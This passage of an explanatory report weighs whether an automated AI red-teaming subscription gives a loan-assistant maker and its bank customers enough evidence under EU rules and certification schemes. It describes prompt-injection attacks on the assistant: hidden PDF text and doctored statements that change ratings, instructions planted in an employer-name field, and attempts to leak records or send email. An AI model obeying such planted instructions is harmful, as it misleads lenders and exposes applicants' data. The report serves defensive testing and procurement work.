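| DORA: suitable tests by independent testers at least yearly, if the assistant supports a critical or important function | Possibly part of the yearly test | Tests of the bank's own set-up, proof of repairs | Each bank, with the maker's cooperation |

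The subscription comes closest to meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirement for regular testing, because it runs tests every week. The European Union also requires the manufacturer's technical documentation to contain reports of the tests it used to verify conformity, so the monthly reports belong there.

But the duty covers the security of the whole product. OWASP's *AI security testing* divides the work into conventional penetration testing, checks on whether the model still behaves as specified, and attacks on the AI itself. The subscription covers only the last of these, so it could miss a flaw in the login page that exposes every applicant's records without any prompt injection.

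### Real use and the test copy

The service attacks a copy of the assistant, so it produces no information about what applicants and loan officers do. If a bank launches a mobile app and half of its applicants start uploading phone photographs, the assistant might misread their incomes for weeks while every Monday run finds no problems. A fraudster could also succeed during those weeks. The maker may have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, but it would learn about it from a bank's logs, complaints or fraud team, not from the subscription.

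Real use can also improve the tests. When a bank's fraud team catches a doctored statement, the maker can add it to the next test run, along with 20 variations.

Attacking a copy keeps fake applications out of the banks' live queues, but every difference between the copy and the live assistant limits what the results show. If the copy uses a fixed version of the language model while the live assistant uses whatever version the supplier currently offers, the tests will miss an unannounced update. If the copy has no customer database, the tests can't show whether an injection would leak a bank's records. The copy can also be weaker than the live system. If it lacks a bank's filter for suspicious uploads, for example, the report will overstate the danger.

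According to CybExer's *AI Assurance Platforms* (2026), the main gap in automated evaluation is that it rarely reproduces a model connected to live tools, behind real security controls, with real staff and a patient attacker. CybExer sells simulated environments for such tests, so it has an interest in pointing out this gap. Still, the maker can narrow it cheaply by connecting the test copy to a database of invented customers and a mail server that records messages without sending them. Each report can then list the remaining differences from the live system.

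### Deciding what is acceptable, and fixing the rest

If six of the 500 statements change a rating on 9 March, the success rate is 1.2%. The service can calculate that rate, but whether it is acceptable depends on factors outside the service, such as whether a loan officer recalculates each rating and how much a bank could lose on one bad loan. The AI Act expects the maker, as the provider, to have set its limit before the test. If the dashboard turns green below 2% because that is the seller's default, the seller has in effect set the maker's risk policy, and nobody at the maker could explain the 2% limit to an authority. The maker also needs a separate limit for each kind of harm, because a leaked customer record is much worse than a misleading draft that an officer corrects.

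Someone then has to fix the weakness behind the six successes. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to remedy vulnerabilities "without delay", in relation to the risks they pose. The European Union's DORA requires banks to prioritise and remedy every issue their tests reveal, and to have a method for confirming that they have fully addressed each weakness.

The next Monday run will repeat the six successful attacks at no extra cost. If all six now fail, the repair may work, or the maker may have added a filter that blocks only those six statements. A proper retest therefore includes reworded attacks and, ideally, a person who tries to get around the repair. The Japanese edition of OWASP's testing guide, *AI セキュリティテスト*, lists calculating the remaining risk and retesting after repairs among the steps of a red-team exercise. A subscription that ends with the report includes neither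 step unless the maker adds them.

The reports also record what the manufacturer knew. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products, where applicable and based on the manufacturer's risk assessment, to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Once that duty applies, a manufacturer that receives a report of six working attacks and ships the next release unchanged will have to explain why nobody could exploit them in practice. It can't avoid this by not testing, because the Act also requires regular tests.

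### Independence and the banks' own duties

The seller is more independent than the maker's engineers because it didn't build the assistant. But the maker pays the seller, chooses the copy to test and the targets, and decides which reports the banks receive. From a bank's point of view, the supplier has commissioned a test of its own product.

EU rules on banks' technology suppliers suggest how much weight such a test carries. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) supplements DORA and covers suppliers that support critical or important functions. It lists five kinds of evidence that a bank can use to judge a prospective supplier:

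- audits or independent assessments by the bank or on its behalf
- independent audit reports that the supplier commissions
- reports by the supplier's own internal auditors
- suitable third-party certifications
- other relevant information, including information from the supplier

The monthly report probably belongs in the last category, since an automated test is neither an audit nor a certificate. The maker would have a better case for the second category if an independent auditor reviewed the tests and reported on them. The bank has to use more than one kind of evidence where appropriate.

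The bank also has to keep doing its own checks on the assistant. Under Springlex's *Article 8 Contractual clauses*, an online copy of part of the regulation, a bank may not rely over time solely on certifications or audit reports provided by the supplier. It may use them only if it is satisfied with the supplier's audit plan and the documents cover the relevant systems and key controls. A bank that received and filed monthly reports for three years but never did its own examination of the assistant would have trouble meeting that standard, because it would be relying on reports that are weaker than an audit report.

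The monthly reports are still useful because the same regulation, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, requires the bank's policy to ensure that suppliers provide appropriate reports, including reports on security. The bank's contract must also give it the right to inspect, audit and test. The bank could use that right to have a tester upload 50 doctored statements through its own web page, with its own settings and database permissions, and see whether the fraud team notices.

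The bank can't transfer its legal responsibility to the maker by contract. It remains fully responsible for complying with DORA, which requires the bank's policy to state that supplier contracts don't relieve it of its obligations. The bank also has work that no tool bought by the maker can do, such as training loan officers to question a rating, keeping the bank's logs, and rehearsing how to process loans with the assistant switched off.

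In the US, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative AI, but banks could sensibly borrow its approach to other models they buy. It describes proper oversight of outside help as sound practice. A bank following this approach could use the maker's reports, but one of its own staff would have to read them critically and decide what they show about the bank's use of the assistant.

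### The same tool as strong evidence

The maker could get much more from the same product by using it differently. It might first list what an attacker could gain from the assistant: a better rating, other applicants' records, or an email sent in the bank's name. It would then write attacks for each goal and set its limits before running them. No attack may expose a record or send an email, and fewer than 1% may change a rating.

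The service attacks every release before it ships and runs every Monday. It also runs when the model's supplier announces an update or someone publishes a relevant attack. Two human testers spend a week testing the assistant each quarter and whenever the language model changes. Staff check a sample of the service's verdicts by hand.

In May, the maker prepares to switch to a new language model. In the run before release, 14 of the 500 attacks (2.8%) change a rating, so the maker delays the release. An engineer traces most of the successes to hidden text in PDF files and changes the code to discard any text that a person couldn't see on the page. When the service repeats the attacks, one succeeds. The human testers then try to get around the fix and find that the assistant also follows instructions in the employer name field. The maker closes that route, tests again, and releases the update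 12 days late. A manager records why the remaining risk is acceptable.

The maker's file for May now contains dated results for known versions, a limit set before the test, a description of each repair, and the retest results. This is good evidence for the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement and for ISO/IEC 42001's requirement to verify that risk treatment works. The evidence is more convincing because the maker accepted a delay to its release when the product failed the test.

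The banks also benefit, because their testers can spend less time on hidden text and more on the banks' database connections and staff. Each bank must still test its own set-up if DORA applies.

### The same tool as decoration

Another maker pays for the same product and connects it only to the assistant's chat window, because that takes ten minutes. The service runs its standard library of prompts for bomb recipes, insults and medical advice. The assistant refuses almost every request, and the dashboard shows 99%. In April, the test copy still runs the October release. The reports go to a shared mailbox that nobody has opened since the engineer who set it up left.

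This maker can truthfully tell a bank that it runs 26,000 attacks a year and links every result to the AI Act, but none of those attacks involved a bank statement.

CSET gives the example of a red team testing a bank's physical security. Lockpicks may be essential for testing the building, but they could make employees suspicious and spoil an attempt to trick them. If the team's tools don't match the bank's real priorities, the test may give the bank a false sense of security. A chat-only connection creates the same problem because it rules out testing the most likely attack on the loan assistant from the start.

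To tell these two makers apart, a bank can ask each to pick a successful attack from the past quarter and show who confirmed it, what the maker changed, and how the changed version performed when testers tried again, because the second maker has no such evidence.

### What buyers should ask for

OWASP, the software security nonprofit, published the most detailed independent advice in February 2026. Its buyers' guide, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, covers consulting services and automated tools, and aims to help buyers recognise superficial offers that test only for jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises the criteria. The right-hand column below applies them to the loan assistant.

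| What the guide looks for | What the maker could ask the seller |
|---|---|
| Custom tests that produce new findings | Which attacks have you devised for products that read documents? |
| Attacks that unfold over several turns | Can you hide half of an instruction in one document and half in the next? |
| Tests of tool calls and actions, not only text | Would you notice if the assistant tried to search the customer database? |
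| Human verification of severe findings | Who confirms a result before we stop a release? |
| Clear metrics and reproducible results | How do you calculate severity, and can our engineers replay the attack? |
| Safe isolation of destructive actions | What happens if an attack makes the assistant delete a file? |
| Specific answers on data handling | How long do you keep our hidden instructions, and which model providers receive them? |

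Help Net Security also lists warning signs, including sellers who pass off stock jailbreak libraries as original work or make vague promises of one-click testing or complete coverage. The question about model providers is easy to overlook, but if the service uses another company's language model to write its attacks, that company may receive the assistant's hidden instructions and a list of the attacks that work.

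In *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), the German security firm usd finds the guide solid but argues that it divides AI systems too neatly into simple and advanced, gives automated tools too much prominence, and leaves out the websites, apps and servers around the AI. usd sells penetration tests by people, so it has a commercial reason to prefer human testers. Its objection to the categories is still convincing, because even a simple assistant becomes riskier when it is connected to the customer database.

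usd also notes that German-speaking markets would call most of the services in the guide penetration tests, not red teaming. A bank in Frankfurt should therefore not assume that a "red teaming" subscription has anything to do with DORA's threat-led tests.

Banks that receive a certificate instead of a test report need to ask different questions. AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents that requires quarterly tests. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the scheme doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking the certificate decides which product counts and which tools and data flows to include. He advises buyers to identify the exact agent, model versions and tools that the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Both requests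 are equally useful for a subscription report.

### Do auditors and regulators accept the reports?

No EU authority, notified body or bank supervisor appears to have said publicly whether it accepts reports from a continuous red teaming product as evidence. CybExer warns buyers that an "audit-ready" report may not be accepted, because an auditor or regulator may ask for more.

The notified bodies' silence matters little for the loan assistant, because its maker carries out its own conformity assessment. A planned European standard, prEN 18285, could help other providers. VDE, a German association that tests and certifies technology, says the standard will list the types of evidence needed for each of the AI Act's requirements. If the final version describes attack test reports, sellers will have a format to follow.

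EU financial authorities formally confirm one kind of red-team exercise, the threat-led penetration test under DORA, by giving the bank an attestation that the test met the requirements. The weekly runs couldn't qualify for one, because these tests must take place on live systems and the testers need proven expertise and professional indemnity insurance. Even this attestation confirms only that the bank carried out the test properly, not that the bank is secure.

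The FDA comes closest to addressing whether a subscription is enough. It asks for an outside firm's original penetration test report, which implies that a dashboard summary would not be enough.

Private certification schemes are more explicit. HITRUST, whose certificates are common in American health care, names AI red teaming as one way to meet a requirement that applies in every HITRUST assessment covering the security of AI systems. The organisation must assess security before it deploys a new model or significantly changed infrastructure, and at least once a year after that. HITRUST's assessors then check a sample of the reports and whether the organisation acted on the results. The requirement doesn't exclude automated tests, so the loan assistant's maker could probably submit its monthly reports. However, the tests have to consider threats specific to AI, and doctored bank statements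 don't test for either of HITRUST's examples, which are data poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives auditors similar instructions. Its guidelines for organisations that use AI call for an independent assessment at least once a year, and the people who manage the AI system must not control it (Cloud Security Alliance). Its *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, for companies that develop models, tells auditors to check whether technical audits such as red teaming are formalised. Under both sets of guidelines, an auditor would want to know who set up the subscription, who can change its scope, and what happens to the findings.

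A maker's own subscription plays a smaller role under AIUC-1. According to Schellman, the scheme's first auditor, AIUC conducts the technical tests itself and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) lists testing procedures among the documents that AIUC gathers in its first review. The subscription could therefore help the maker prepare, but AIUC would still attack the assistant with its own scenarios. Sensiba, a second audit firm with provisional accreditation, says auditors must also review production code, configuration and logs, none of which appear in a report on weekly attacks against a test copy.

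Before it pays for a subscription, the maker can answer part of this question by showing a sample report to its largest bank customers and its ISO auditor. They can say which versions, attacks and repair records they would need to see, and the maker can write those requirements into its contract with the seller.
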